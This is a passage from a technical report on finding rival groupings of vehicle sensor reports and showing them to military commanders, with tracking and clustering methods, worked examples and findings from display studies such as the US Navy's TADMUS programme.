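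When G is positive but too small to justify the delay, the system can show the leading grouping at once, with a mark beside any vehicle whose place is in doubt, and show the rival grouping when the commander has more time. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* gives a way to choose that moment by weighing the disruption of interrupting someone now against the harm of letting the information wait. In the six-vehicle example, the commander would see grouping II immediately, with a mark on C, and could open grouping I after giving the first orders.

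## Finding the rival groupings worth reporting

A program can apply the rule for deciding when to show a rival grouping only if it has found one. The 2001 program discards runners-up at the platoon level and never looks for them at the vehicle level. Engineers and statisticians have several methods for finding rival groupings, and each method misses different ones.

### Keeping several explanations as reports arrive

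Multiple hypothesis tracking puts off the choice between explanations, because later reports may show which one was right. *Autonomous Angles-Only Multi-Target Tracking for Spacecraft Swarms* (2020) describes a version for satellites. The program starts with a few hypotheses, each a complete account of which report came from which object. When new reports arrive, it does the following:

1. Extend every hypothesis in each allowed way. A new report may belong to a known object, a new object or nothing at all.
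2. Score the extended hypotheses.
3. Keep the best k and delete the rest.
4. Go back a fixed number of rounds and delete every hypothesis that disagrees, at that point, with the current leader.

The output is a ranked list of at most k hypotheses. Programs often use Murty's method to avoid scoring every extension. It finds the best match between reports and objects, then forbids each pairing in that match in turn to find the next best.

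The amount of computation depends on whether the limit k applies to each hypothesis separately or to all of them together. *Multiple Hypothesis Hypergraph Tracking for Posture Identification in Embryonic Caenorhabditis elegans* (2021), which tracks the movements of worm embryos, compares the two. Keeping the three best extensions of every hypothesis gives 59,049 hypotheses after ten rounds, while the more usual choice of keeping the three best overall leaves three after every round. *A Merge/Split Algorithm for Multitarget Tracking Using Generalized Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filters* (2019) reports that its tracker typically didn't need a large k.

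A small k can delete a rival before the evidence for it arrives. Suppose the six vehicles from the earlier example arrive in alphabetical order, and the program allows at most two groups. Once C has arrived, there are four possibilities:

| Grouping | Metaconflict |
|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C} | 0.020 |
| {A, C} and {B} | 0.100 |
| {B, C} and {A} | 0.100 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.206 |

A program that keeps only three hypotheses deletes the last one and loses grouping I as a result. After D, E and F arrive, grouping II wins with 0.250 and appears to have no serious competitor, although grouping I would have scored 0.253. Keeping four hypotheses would have preserved grouping I.

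### Drawing groupings at random

Another approach is to draw many groupings at random, so that more probable ones are drawn more often. This needs a probability model that gives the chance of receiving these reports if a given grouping were true.

*Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (Wolf, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) provides such a model for cars that share what they detect at a road junction. For each group of tracks, it combines how well the positions agree with the probability that exactly those sensors detected the object. Unlike metaconflict, the second part can count in favour of a group. Suppose five sensors each detect an object 80 percent of the time, and four of them report something at one spot. The chance of that pattern is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082 for one object. For two objects, each detected by two of the four sensors, it is (0.8²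 × 0.2³)² = 0.000026. That favours one object by a factor of 3,125, before the program compares the exact positions.

Their search works like this:

1. Put every track in a group by itself.
2. Take one track and list the possible moves: leave it, split it off, move it to another group, or merge its whole group with another.
3. Calculate how much each move would multiply the likelihood of the grouping.
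4. Pick a move at random, with chances proportional to those numbers, and save the result.
5. Go on to the next track, and repeat the whole round 50 to 200 times.

The time per round grows with the square of the number of tracks. When the sensors detected almost everything, the search sometimes got stuck because it had to pass through very unlikely groupings to reach a better one. Wolf and colleagues use the search to find good groupings, so how often a grouping turns up need not match its probability. Statisticians use related methods, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which the frequencies do match if the program runs long enough.

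Wolf and colleagues also checked whether the most likely grouping gave the best final picture. In simulations with 8 or 20 objects, they merged the tracks in each group into one position and counted missed objects, false objects and position errors. Some of the five or ten best groupings could give a smaller error than the most likely one, though when detection was nearly perfect, some of the runners-up were much worse. These results are a reason to keep some of the runners-up, but an operator can't use the comparison to choose among them because it relied on the objects' true positions.

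Random draws produce far too many groupings to show anyone. When Wade and Ghahramani drew 10,000 groupings of 82 galaxies, 9,636 were different. Even a sample that large can omit plausible groupings, and *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025) raises this problem with methods that consider only the groupings drawn. Page, Barrientos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* that any summary of the draws will mislead if the model is poor or the sampler has not explored widely enough.

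### Listing every grouping near the best

A program can also list every grouping within a margin of the best, which leaves nothing to chance. Venkateswaran, Sankar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustly Estimating Heterogeneity in Factorial Data Using Rashomon Partitions*, include a grouping if

P(grouping) ≥ (1 − τ) × P(best grouping)

where P is the posterior probability and τ is the chosen margin. If grouping II has a probability of 0.51 and τ is 0.1, the limit is 0.459, so grouping I qualifies with 0.49.

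The simplest procedure finds the best grouping, excludes it and solves the problem again, repeating until the next answer falls outside the margin. Arinik and colleagues note that this builds a new search tree each time, while faster methods continue searching the first tree. The list is complete if the program finishes, but it may never finish. The list may also be very long. In a related problem, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) write in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that near-best decision trees can number more than 10¹² with only ten yes-or-no features.

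Venkateswaran and colleagues shorten the search by ruling out groupings that make no sense in their field. Unit templates could do the same for platoons. A column of eight carriers can be split into two groups in 127 ways, but a limit of four carriers per group leaves only 35.

Arslan and colleagues instead produce the list in order, best first, so that a user can stop at any time. Their program keeps a sorted list for each part of the problem and combines the parts only as needed. After the best pair, the next candidates combine the best of one list with the second best of the other. The same method would work for separate areas of a battlefield, because their logarithmic weights of conflict add. With two areas that each contain six vehicles like A to F, the four best combinations have weights between 0.57 and 0.59 and the fifth has a weight above 5, so a program that lists them in order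 can stop at that jump.

### How different are two groupings?

Many of the groupings on such a list are nearly the same, so the program needs to measure how much they differ. One measure is the number of pairs of vehicles that are together in one grouping and apart in the other. Six vehicles form 15 pairs, and Groupings I and II differ on the five that include C.

Wade and Ghahramani prefer the variation of information, which measures how much the groups in one grouping tell you about the groups in the other:

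VI(X, Y) = 2H(X, Y) − H(X) − H(Y)

H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits about which group a randomly chosen vehicle belongs to. A group containing a share p of the vehicles adds −p log₂ p. Grouping I has two groups of three, so its entropy is 1. Grouping II has groups of two and four, so its entropy is 0.918. To find the joint entropy H(X, Y), the program divides the vehicles by both groupings, into {A, B}, {C} and {D, E, F}. The joint entropy is 1.459, so the distance is 2 × 1.459 − 1 − 0.918, or exactly 1 bit. The maximum distance for six vehicles is log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits.

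The choice of measure can change which grouping a program picks as the most central. In one of Wade and Ghahramani's simulations, 1,600 points came from four overlapping groups. The variation of information gave an estimate of four groups, while pair counting gave 41 because it put doubtful points into small groups of their own.

Balocchi and Wade (2025), in *Beyond point estimation*, show how to divide the distance between two groupings among the items. Groupings I and II are 1 bit apart, of which C contributes 0.60, A and B 0.10 each, and D, E and F 0.07 each. A program could use these numbers to decide which vehicle to mark on the map.

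Neither measure accounts for what matters to a commander. In the column of eight carriers, one grouping puts the front four and back four in separate platoons, and another assigns alternate vehicles to different platoons. These groupings are 2 bits apart, out of a maximum of 3, yet both show two full platoons. Groupings I and II are only 1 bit apart but can require different defences.

False alarms cause a worse problem. Suppose one account says that vehicle 1 is a false alarm and vehicles 2, 3 and 4 form a platoon. Another says that vehicle 1 is real and the other three are false alarms. If the program treats false alarms as another group, both accounts become {1} and {2, 3, 4}, and the distance between them is zero. Li and Wade (2026) use a similar example in *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* to argue for a separate penalty when two accounts disagree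 about which items are real.

### What the good groupings agree on

The common core of several groupings is the set of items they all group the same way. For groupings I and II, the core is {A, B} and {D, E, F}, and C is contested. An officer can rely on the core without choosing between the two groupings, as long as no other grouping deserves attention.

Page and colleagues look for a core, the largest set of items whose grouping is the same in at least a chosen share of the random draws, such as 95 percent. They tried this on four clusters of 25 points with one extra point in the middle. When the clusters were compact, the core contained everything except the middle point, which could belong to any of the four clusters or stand alone, leaving five possible groupings. The method is less useful when many items can trade places. If all 35 even splits of the carrier column are equally likely,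 no pair of carriers is together in 95 percent of them, or apart in 95 percent. The method then has no core to report, even though every split has two full platoons.

A more familiar summary is the co-assignment matrix, a table giving the probability that each pair of items belongs together. The program calculates each entry by adding the probabilities of all groupings that put the pair together. If grouping I has a made-up probability of 0.49 and grouping II has 0.51, the entry is 1 for A and B, 0.49 for A and C, and 0.51 for C and D.

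Wade and Ghahramani found that the matrix understates uncertainty. In a simulation with 200 points, it indicated doubt about only a few, while the plausible groupings had anywhere from 4 to 16 groups. The matrix also can't show whether doubts are connected. Suppose two areas each have a vehicle like C. There are two possible maps if one setting decides both cases and four if the cases are independent, but the matrix is the same either way.

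To measure the uncertainty about the whole grouping, Wade and Ghahramani use a 95 percent credible ball:

1. Draw many groupings from the posterior.
2. Find a central grouping, the one with the smallest average distance to the draws.
3. Increase the radius around it until 95 percent of the draws are inside.
4. Report the most distant groupings inside the ball, including those with the fewest and the most groups.

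For the 82 galaxies, the central grouping had 3 groups and the radius was 1.83 bits. Groupings within that radius ranged from 2 to 15 groups, which an analyst could not have known from the central grouping alone.

When there are two separate favourites, the ball may also include many irrelevant groupings that lie between them, as Friel and Rastelli (2018) point out in *Discussion of the article "Bayesian cluster analysis"*. In the six-vehicle example, a ball around grouping II needs a radius of 1 bit to include grouping I, and it then covers 29 of the 203 possible groupings. One of these puts all six vehicles in a single platoon and has the worst score of all. In practice, Wade and Ghahramani report only groupings that turned up in the draws, which would leave that one out. Even so, telling a commander "within 1 bit of grouping II" would not make it clear that C might belong with the tanks.

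### Choosing a few that differ

Friel and Rastelli suggest listing all groupings above some probability. That works for six vehicles, but on larger problems the most probable groupings tend to be near-copies of each other. In an example from Balocchi and Wade, the 601 most probable groupings were one large group and 600 versions of it with a single item split off. The data also supported a division into two large groups, but it was not among the 601.

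Their method, WASABI, looks for a few groupings that together represent all the draws:

1. Choose a number L, and start with L draws that are far apart.
2. Assign every draw to the nearest of these representatives.
3. Replace each representative with the grouping that has the smallest average distance to the draws assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result hardly changes.

The output is L groupings, each with a weight equal to its share of the draws. In the same example, with L set to 2, the single group had a weight of about 0.50 and the division into two groups had the rest. Each weight applies to a family of similar groupings, so it is not the probability that the grouping that represents the family is exactly right.

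Another example shows that a central grouping can hide the alternatives. The data came from four overlapping groups, and the central grouping merged three of them. WASABI found three representatives, each with a different merger. The central grouping was a compromise between these alternatives and was not among them.

WASABI's running time grows in proportion to the number of items and the number of draws. It can settle on a poor set of representatives, so Balocchi and Wade recommend running it from several starting points. They choose L by looking for a bend in a curve, the elbow method that Erich Schubert criticised. For a commander's screen, a fixed limit of two or three may be easier to defend, since it is based on how much time the reader has. Li and Wade have extended WASABI to groupings with false alarms.

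### Turning scores into probabilities

WASABI and the credible ball both require samples from a posterior distribution, which the Swedish score doesn't provide. Groupings I and II have plausibilities of 0.747 and 0.750. Dividing each by their sum gives 49.9 and 50.1 percent, which look like probabilities, but rescaling the scores adds no evidence.

A common way to build a posterior from a score is to make the probability of each grouping proportional to

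prior × exp(−λ × weight of conflict)

where λ, the learning rate, determines how strongly a difference in score counts. Li and Wade note that methods of this kind need a calibrated learning rate. It does the same job as one divided by the temperature in the annealing search. With equal priors and only these two groupings, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 takes the probability of grouping II from 50.1 to 98 percent, although the evidence is the same.

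To choose λ, designers need past cases with known answers. They could get these from exercises in which every vehicle carries a satellite tracker. When the program gives claims such as "C belongs with D" a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent of those claims should be true. Checking that figure to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 independent cases, and successive minutes of one exercise are not independent. The cases also have to include enough close calls, because a program can do well overall by getting the easy pairs right.

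Even then, the calibration holds only for similar conditions. Calibration from an exercise in open fields is of little use in a forest, or against an enemy who uses decoys. A full probability model like that of Wolf and colleagues doesn't need λ, but it needs detection probabilities. In their traffic simulation, the method did noticeably worse when it assumed the same detection probability everywhere than when it accounted for each sensor's range.

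### How wide should the margin be?

Without calibrated probabilities, a program can still report that two groupings are too close to separate if someone has set a sensible margin. Arslan and colleagues write that users rarely know the right margin in advance. A margin that is too small returns too few models, and one that is too large can return billions.

The margin is sometimes easy to choose. For the six vehicles in two groups, any margin from 0.01 to 0.7 gives only groupings I and II.

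When there is no such gap, designers can derive a margin from the errors they expect in the inputs. Suppose each of C's five conflicts could be off by 0.01. In the worst case, these errors would change the difference between the two scores by about 0.04. A lead smaller than that could be due to the errors alone, so 0.04 is a reasonable margin.

If the program does have probabilities, it should add up those of similar groupings before applying the margin. The earlier example had eight three-platoon groupings at 0.10 each and a leader at 0.20. Without adding them up first, a τ of 0.4 would set the limit at 0.12 and exclude all eight, although three platoons are much more likely than two.

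### Keeping the rivals that would change a decision

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar surplus of plans. Its program decides where to place up to 16 friendly platoons among 14 locations, which allows about 2 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. It simulates several thousand of them against an invading battalion whose movements come from the 2003 Swedish demonstration. It then clusters similar plans and displays the best plan from each of the top ten clusters.

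Schubert and colleagues argue against presenting only the best plan, because the commander could then only accept or reject it, and might end up ignoring the system. A plain list of the best plans would not help much either, since many of them look alike. Their measure of difference therefore combines structure and outcome:

difference = 1 − (1 − s/n)(1 − v)

Here s is the number of platoons that the two plans put in different places, n is the total number of platoons, and v is the difference in outcome as a share of the full range. Two plans for seven platoons have a difference of 0.23 if they place one platoon differently and their outcomes differ by a tenth of the range. With seven platoons, the program found 51 clusters, only two of which contained a winning plan.

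The program groups plans, not evidence. It takes the enemy's platoons and routes from the simulation's own records, so it never has to ask whether the enemy has two platoons or three. Schubert and colleagues also leave open how commanders would interact with it. But the idea of comparing both structure and consequences carries over to groupings of reports:

1. Collect the groupings within the margin.
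2. Describe each one by the facts that the staff said beforehand would matter, such as the number, type and location of platoons and whether any vehicle is missing.
3. Combine groupings with the same description, and add up their probabilities if the program has them.
4. Estimate the loss from each available action under each description, and combine descriptions whose losses are nearly the same throughout.
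5. Keep the leading description and any other that would change the best action.

Suppose the six vehicles are near the column of eight carriers. Each of the 35 even splits of the column can be paired with either of the two groupings of the six vehicles, which gives 70 complete maps with scores from 0.27 to 0.29. If the staff care only about how many platoons there are and which ones are complete, step 3 reduces the 70 maps to two.

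Step 4 compares the losses from every action because two descriptions can have the same best action and still differ in how dangerous a mistake would be. In the earlier example of the two approaches, waiting for a drone was better than concentrating the defence if grouping I had a probability above 25 percent. If concentrating by mistake caused a loss of 50 instead of 5, waiting would be better whenever that probability was above about 2 percent.

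A grouping with a probability of 2 percent would fall outside most margins, so the program would drop it in step 1. The staff can guard against this by naming the few possibilities that would be disastrous to miss, such as a second platoon on the northern road. For each one, the program can run one extra search for the best grouping that includes it and report how far that grouping is behind the top grouping overall.

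## Ways of showing rival groupings, and how well they have worked

Once a program has found groupings I and II, it has to show them on a screen that an officer may look at for only a few seconds. The formats range from a single vague symbol to a table of evidence. Formats that give more information generally take longer to read.

In the experiments closest to this problem, people judged single objects, for example deciding whether an aircraft was hostile, or picked one answer from a list. Their results may not carry over to groupings. A label next to an aircraft's symbol can express all the doubt about whether it is hostile, but doubt about C affects two platoons at once, and the officer has to keep both versions in mind. A format that works well for labels may therefore be too slow for groupings or leave too much out. A format that confuses people with labels will probably do no better with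 groupings.

### A vaguer label, or an "either, or"

The simplest format is a less specific label. "Six tracked vehicles, probably two platoons" is true under both groupings and takes no longer to read than a more specific label. But it omits the possibility of an unseen carrier, which is the reason to send a drone. A single sentence, "C belongs either with tanks A and B or with carriers D, E and F", retains that possibility.

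The 2001 program by Cantwell and colleagues could show an "either, or" for close unit types. That format can't express the doubt about C, because each of the program's hypotheses also excludes every other observed vehicle from the unit.

The program's scoring of "either, or" statements causes another difficulty. It gave each statement the conflict of its best-fitting alternative, so adding alternatives never made the score worse. A statement that listed every known type of unit would have scored as well as the best single type. Only the rule for what counts as "close enough" therefore keeps such a statement informative, and Cantwell and colleagues give no value for it. They also report no test of the option with users.

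Several "either, or" statements can describe many possible maps in little space. But if several of those choices depend on the same uncertain setting, the screen has to show that the choices for those vehicles are linked, or the officer will worry about combinations that can't occur.

A symbol can also be made deliberately vague. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, cite an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which degraded or blended icons improved performance on a radar identification task. For C, a program could blend the tank and carrier symbols. That would show doubt about C's type, but it wouldn't show the officer that the carrier platoon next to it may be incomplete.

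### Marking the vehicle in doubt

The next format shows what the groupings have in common and marks where they differ. The map shows A and B as tanks in one platoon and D, E and F as carriers in another. C appears as an outline with a question mark and a thin line to each platoon. This gives the officer only one extra mark to read.

Designers then have to decide how much explanation to put next to the mark. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two designs for a tactical map. Software identified targets in a simulated battle, and the map showed how probable each identity was. One design printed the probabilities in a label, while the other showed a dot that users had to move the pointer over to see the details. The researchers paused the scenario at decision points to test how well users understood the situation. Users understood it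 best with the printed labels, which ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities. The study had a small sample and tested only two designs, so it is weak evidence for labels in general, but it is still a reason not to hide the doubt about C behind a click.

A review by DST Group, Australia's defence science organisation, describes a contrasting result. In a target identification task, people did worse when a symbol that already showed the degree of uncertainty came with written confidence levels than when they saw the symbol alone. The review suggests information overload as a possible reason. The two results may be compatible, because the written levels largely repeated what the symbol showed, whereas the labels on the tactical map saved people from having to look for the numbers. If so, the text next to C should add something the question mark can't show, such as "with tanks or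 carriers?", instead of repeating that C is uncertain.

An animated map could keep switching between groupings I and II. Some charts show uncertainty in a similar way, as a series of frames that each show one possible outcome. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) cites evidence that people estimate a range of outcomes better from such frames than from error bars. But DST Group's review found that animated displays of uncertainty generally worked less well than static ones in decision tasks. On a battlefield map, an officer could also mistake the switching for real movement.

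Marks become less useful when there are too many. For *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (1995), the German naval psychologist Bernard Rummel interviewed 16 US Navy officers about a planned display. Several worried about a growing number of alerts. Existing systems already produced up to ten a minute, and users often switched them off. Users would probably do the same with a program that put a question mark on every vehicle that fit almost as well elsewhere, so the program should mark only the vehicles whose placement could change a decision.

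Even a clear display of uncertainty may not improve decisions. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* reports an experiment with a simulated helicopter landing in mountainous terrain. Neither time pressure nor uncertainty shown on the map affected the accuracy of people's decisions.

### Two or three maps with weights

A screen can also show each grouping as a separate small map with its weight underneath, such as 51 percent for grouping II and 49 percent for grouping I. The consequences are easy to see because each map shows complete platoons. But the two maps contain twelve symbols in total, and the officer has to find the one that changes places. With a company of 17 vehicles on each side, that search could take longer than reading a sentence about the difference. Fading everything the maps have in common would help.

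The weights can change which alternative people choose, as Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, found with 104 people who played the part of customer service staff. For each of ten emails, an AI ranked eight prepared replies by how well they fitted. One group saw the scores as decimal numbers, and the other saw them as green, yellow or red traffic lights. The researchers told participants that the top reply was right 80 percent of the time. For two emails it was wrong, and the right reply was in second place:

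| Scores of the top two replies | Traffic lights | Correct choices with lights | Correct choices with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow, yellow | 45 of 51 | 35 of 53 |
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow, red | 43 of 51 | 51 of 53 |

When the scores were close, two equal lights left the choice to the person, and 88 percent chose correctly. Only 66 percent did so with numbers, which always show one option ahead. When the scores were further apart, the red light seems to have discouraged some people from choosing the right reply, and numbers worked better.

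The experiment gives only limited support for showing near-ties as equal. Each result depends on a single email, and the emails did not appear in random order. About half the participants were students. The groups also differed significantly on a third email, for which the AI's top reply was right, and Markus and colleagues could not explain the difference. The top reply got a yellow light or a score below 0.80 only when it was wrong, which made these warnings more reliable than those of any real system. If the top answer in a near-tie had sometimes been right, equal lights might have led people away from it.

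Participants could also reread the email and work out the right reply, but an officer with groupings I and II on the screen often has nothing comparable to check. Equal marks would keep a lead of two percentage points from looking like a recommendation, but they wouldn't help the officer tell which grouping is right.

The traffic lights did not make the work feel easier. Participants who saw them rated their workload at 31.9 out of 100, compared with 27.3 for those who saw numbers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Markus and colleagues suggest that choosing between two equal options may itself be a burden. They also cite research in which people had to slow down to take in uncertainty information. In other studies they cite, designs that forced people to think about each recommendation reduced overreliance on the AI, but took more mental effort and were less pleasant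 to use.

Metaconflict scores aren't probabilities, so "too close to call" describes groupings within the stated margin more accurately than "51 percent" does. If the designers have produced calibrated probabilities, the screen can show them on request.

Designers also have to decide what happens when a new report changes the ranking of the groupings. The Navy display in Rummel's interviews handled this sensibly. When the ranking of its explanations changed, the buttons for choosing between them changed places, but the explanation the officer had selected stayed on the screen. It stayed even if new evidence ruled it out, with the message "Disqualified by new evidence". A program could treat maps the same way, so that an officer working from grouping II would not suddenly see it replaced by grouping I because of a weak report.

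### The evidence for each grouping

None of these formats tells the officer why C is hard to place. A table of evidence can do so. This one assumes, as before, that C's conflicts with the other vehicles come entirely from distance:

| | C with the carriers (II) | C with the tanks (I) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | C is 22 to 29 metres closer to the carriers than to the tanks | The groups fit the known platoon types slightly better |
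| Must assume | Three of five tanks are out of sight | Two of five tanks and one of four carriers are out of sight |

An officer can see at once from the table how weak the evidence is, since 29 metres is too little to justify committing a reserve force. The table also shows that both groupings depend on vehicles nobody has seen. But it takes perhaps 20 seconds to read, and a commander with several near-ties on the map won't have time to read one for each.

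Intelligence analysts make similar tables by hand in the analysis of competing hypotheses. They list the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then look for the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Metaconflict ranks groupings the same way. *A Layered Dempster-Shafer Approach to Scenario Construction and Analysis*, from a US national laboratory, calls creating and comparing rival scenarios perhaps the greatest challenge for intelligence analysis systems. It describes an interface that uses Dempster-Shafer theory, as the Swedish programs do, to compare distinct hypotheses, and demonstrates the interface on sample problems.

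### What the US Navy tried

The US Navy built such a display and tested it with experienced officers as part of its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which began after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner. The display was for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who work together in the combat information centre to decide how to respond to approaching aircraft and ships.

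Officers on a warship often face several explanations that fit the same facts. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) gives the example of an aircraft that heads for the ship and doesn't answer radio warnings. It may be attacking, it may only be harassing the ship, or it may not have a radio that can receive the warnings. About twelve variables would help officers decide, but many of them fit more than one explanation. For example, officers generally don't consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and are more wary of one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly in between.

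In early tests, officers sometimes kept their first assessment of an aircraft no matter what they learned later. They also made grouping errors when they confused track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and connected events with the wrong aircraft.

One early design, the SABER window, showed three explanations side by side, such as attack, harassment and an aircraft in distress, with the most plausible on the left. Under each explanation, it listed the supporting evidence and what an officer would have to assume to accept it. For example, to accept that an aircraft was in distress, an officer might have to assume that its radio had failed. The window didn't list evidence against an explanation, because the designers expected such evidence either to rule the explanation out or to appear as support for another one.

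Rummel showed the officers two versions of this window. One listed all the evidence, and the other left out evidence common to all three explanations so that officers could concentrate on the differences. Nine of the eleven officers who gave a preference chose the full list, though Rummel does not treat the difference as statistically significant. The main objections to the shorter list were that officers couldn't check whether the system had considered everything, and that the same fact can mean different things under different explanations, as rapid acceleration does in an attack and in an emergency. Two officers suggested dimming the shared evidence or listing it separately, which would also work for the evidence that groupings I and II share.

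Some officers doubted that they would use the window. One captain made almost the same argument as Cantwell and colleagues, that the window took time to use and someone who had that time wouldn't need it. The captain also thought it would clutter the screen if it included all the relevant variables. Another officer said that captains and tactical action officers accept or reject an identification but "do not work on the ID problem". Others saw uses for it outside the critical moments, such as briefing a captain who had just arrived or learning the situation in the first 45 minutes of a watch.

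These objections fit what the Navy knew about how officers decide. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) cites an analysis of how captains and tactical action officers assessed situations. They matched what they saw to something they had experienced before in 87 percent of cases, and built a new explanation for the facts in 12 percent. A table of competing explanations mainly helps when officers have to build a new explanation, and those cases include some of the most dangerous situations.

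The next version replaced the SABER window with a module called Basis for Assessment. For the assessment an officer was considering, such as "threat" or "non-threat", it listed the evidence for, the evidence against and the necessary assumptions. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that people tend to think of only a few explanations early on and find it hard to add more later, even when new facts contradict the first ones. Listing the evidence against was meant to counter this. They also cite Tolcott and Marvin's 1988 study of Army intelligence analysts, in which explicitly displaying uncertainty about the locations of enemy units could reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That study is closer to the grouping problem than most because it concerned enemy units, but the uncertainty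 was about where the units were, not which vehicles belonged to them.

### What the Navy's test found

Morrison and colleagues tested a complete system that included this module. Eight teams of expert officers each worked through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios, two with their usual displays alone and two with the new system added. The researchers varied the order across the 32 runs. Each scenario presented many aircraft and ships in a short time, and a significant number were hard to interpret.

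At set times, the researchers asked each team which aircraft and ships mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the new system named significantly more of the critical ones at the early and middle checks. There was no clear difference at the late check, perhaps because the critical ones were obvious by then.

The teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not warn aircraft or illuminate them with radar any more often, but some of the Navy's experts thought this was a poor measure, since a captain who understood the situation might have good reason to avoid provocative steps. Team members exchanged less sensor information by voice because more of it was on the screen. A slightly larger share of their talk was about the critical aircraft and ships, but that difference was not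 significant.

The officers rated the system 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use. Observers who checked once a minute found them attending to it 66 percent of the time.

It is much less clear whether the table of evidence helped. The researchers could not measure the effect of each module separately, and the officers mostly used the upper half of the screen, which showed the aircraft's current data, its recent path and the actions due, but not the Basis for Assessment module. The improvements may therefore have come largely from better-organised data and reminders. Support for the table comes from the officers' opinions rather than measured results. The officers said it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to look, and they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft.

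The scores for defensive action are also in some doubt. Morrison and colleagues used a modified version of a Navy performance index in which experts judge what a team did and when. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, a 1999 plan for the programme's last experiment, Johnston, Paris and Smith call getting those experts to agree "a major challenge" and describe changes to the index and to the experts' training.

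That last experiment was to compare eight six-person teams using their usual displays with eight teams that had both the new system and about five and a half hours of training. Any improvement in the second group could therefore have come from the display, the training or both. Five other teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to refine the procedure. *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1998) repeats the favourable results of the first evaluation in its summary, but adds that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train people to use them.

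The programme shows that experts will use an additional screen in a fast simulation, and that using it can be associated with better awareness and quicker defence. It doesn't show that seeing several explanations makes people more likely to choose the right one. Its system dealt with the intentions of one selected aircraft or ship at a time, and never with rival ways of dividing the same reports among units.

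### The most likely beside the most dangerous

Military staffs commonly plan for both the enemy's most likely course of action and the most dangerous one. A screen could show groupings the same way, with the best-scoring grouping on the left and the one that would be most harmful to ignore on the right. Two short descriptions are quick to read, and officers already know the idea.

Which grouping is most dangerous depends on the plan. In the earlier example of the two approaches, grouping I is dangerous for a commander who concentrates the defence, and grouping II for one who splits it. A program that doesn't have the plan can't choose the right-hand picture, but it can print a sentence such as "If you concentrate here, the other approach may be open."

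This format could also make people too quick to see a threat. *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014) tested 22 experienced air traffic operators, who identified objects in an air defence scenario with a few minutes for each decision. One group saw how uncertain the sensor data were. Line thickness showed the accuracy of the readings, semi-transparent circles showed possible positions, and a number from 0 to 1 gave the quality of each track.

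The operators who saw the uncertainty labelled more objects hostile or suspect and gave them higher priorities. They needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification, took no longer and reported no greater workload. But seeing the uncertainty made no significant difference to correct identifications, missed threats, false alarms or the operators' confidence. With only 22 people in the study, a small difference could easily have gone undetected. The researchers suggest that experts may assume the worst when safety is at stake and they see uncertainty. If so, a screen that also displays the most dangerous grouping could strengthen that tendency.

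Gardony and colleagues found a worrying effect in soldiers who had to decide whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy. In virtual reality, 36 US soldiers, 29 of whom were included in the analysis, judged the figure by its camouflage, which was sometimes a mixture of the friendly and enemy patterns. In one round they saw only a box around the figure. In the other two, a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots also showed how likely it was to be an enemy, and this estimate became more accurate as the figure got closer.

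Neither the bar nor the dots clearly changed the overall error rate. For figures that started far away in unmixed camouflage, however, the soldiers lost some of their usual caution about calling someone an enemy:

| Display | Share of "enemy" answers that were wrong | Share of "friend" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Bar | 39% | 39% |
| Ten dots | 33% | 37% |

These estimates have wide margins. The 18 percent, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34 percent. For figures that started closer, the soldiers stayed cautious with all three displays. Gardony and colleagues conclude that people relied more on the estimate when they couldn't see well for themselves. A commander at a headquarters usually can't see the vehicles at all, so he or she might rely on it at least as much, although the experiment did not test that.

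How much harm this does depends on how people can respond. If they respond to the dangerous grouping by sending a drone, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If they respond with a strike, the harm could be far greater. A very unlikely grouping also needs a label such as "unlikely", because it takes up half the screen and would otherwise look as probable as the other one.

### What to look for next

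In the last format, the system suggests an observation that would distinguish the groupings. For the six vehicles, it could suggest a closer look at C to see whether it is a tank or a carrier, or a search for a fourth carrier near D, E and F.

A program can compare the two suggestions if it has a probability for each possible result. In an example with made-up numbers, grouping I has a probability of 0.49 and means that C is a tank, while grouping II has a probability of 0.51 and means that C is a carrier. A drone that looks at C identifies its type correctly 90 percent of the time. A search for a fourth carrier finds one 60 percent of the time if grouping I is right. If grouping II is right, the search still finds one 5 percent of the time, because a carrier from another platoon may be passing through.

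| Observation | Result | Probability of grouping I afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Look at C | Tank | 0.90 |
| Look at C | Carrier | 0.10 |
| Search for a fourth carrier | Found | 0.92 |
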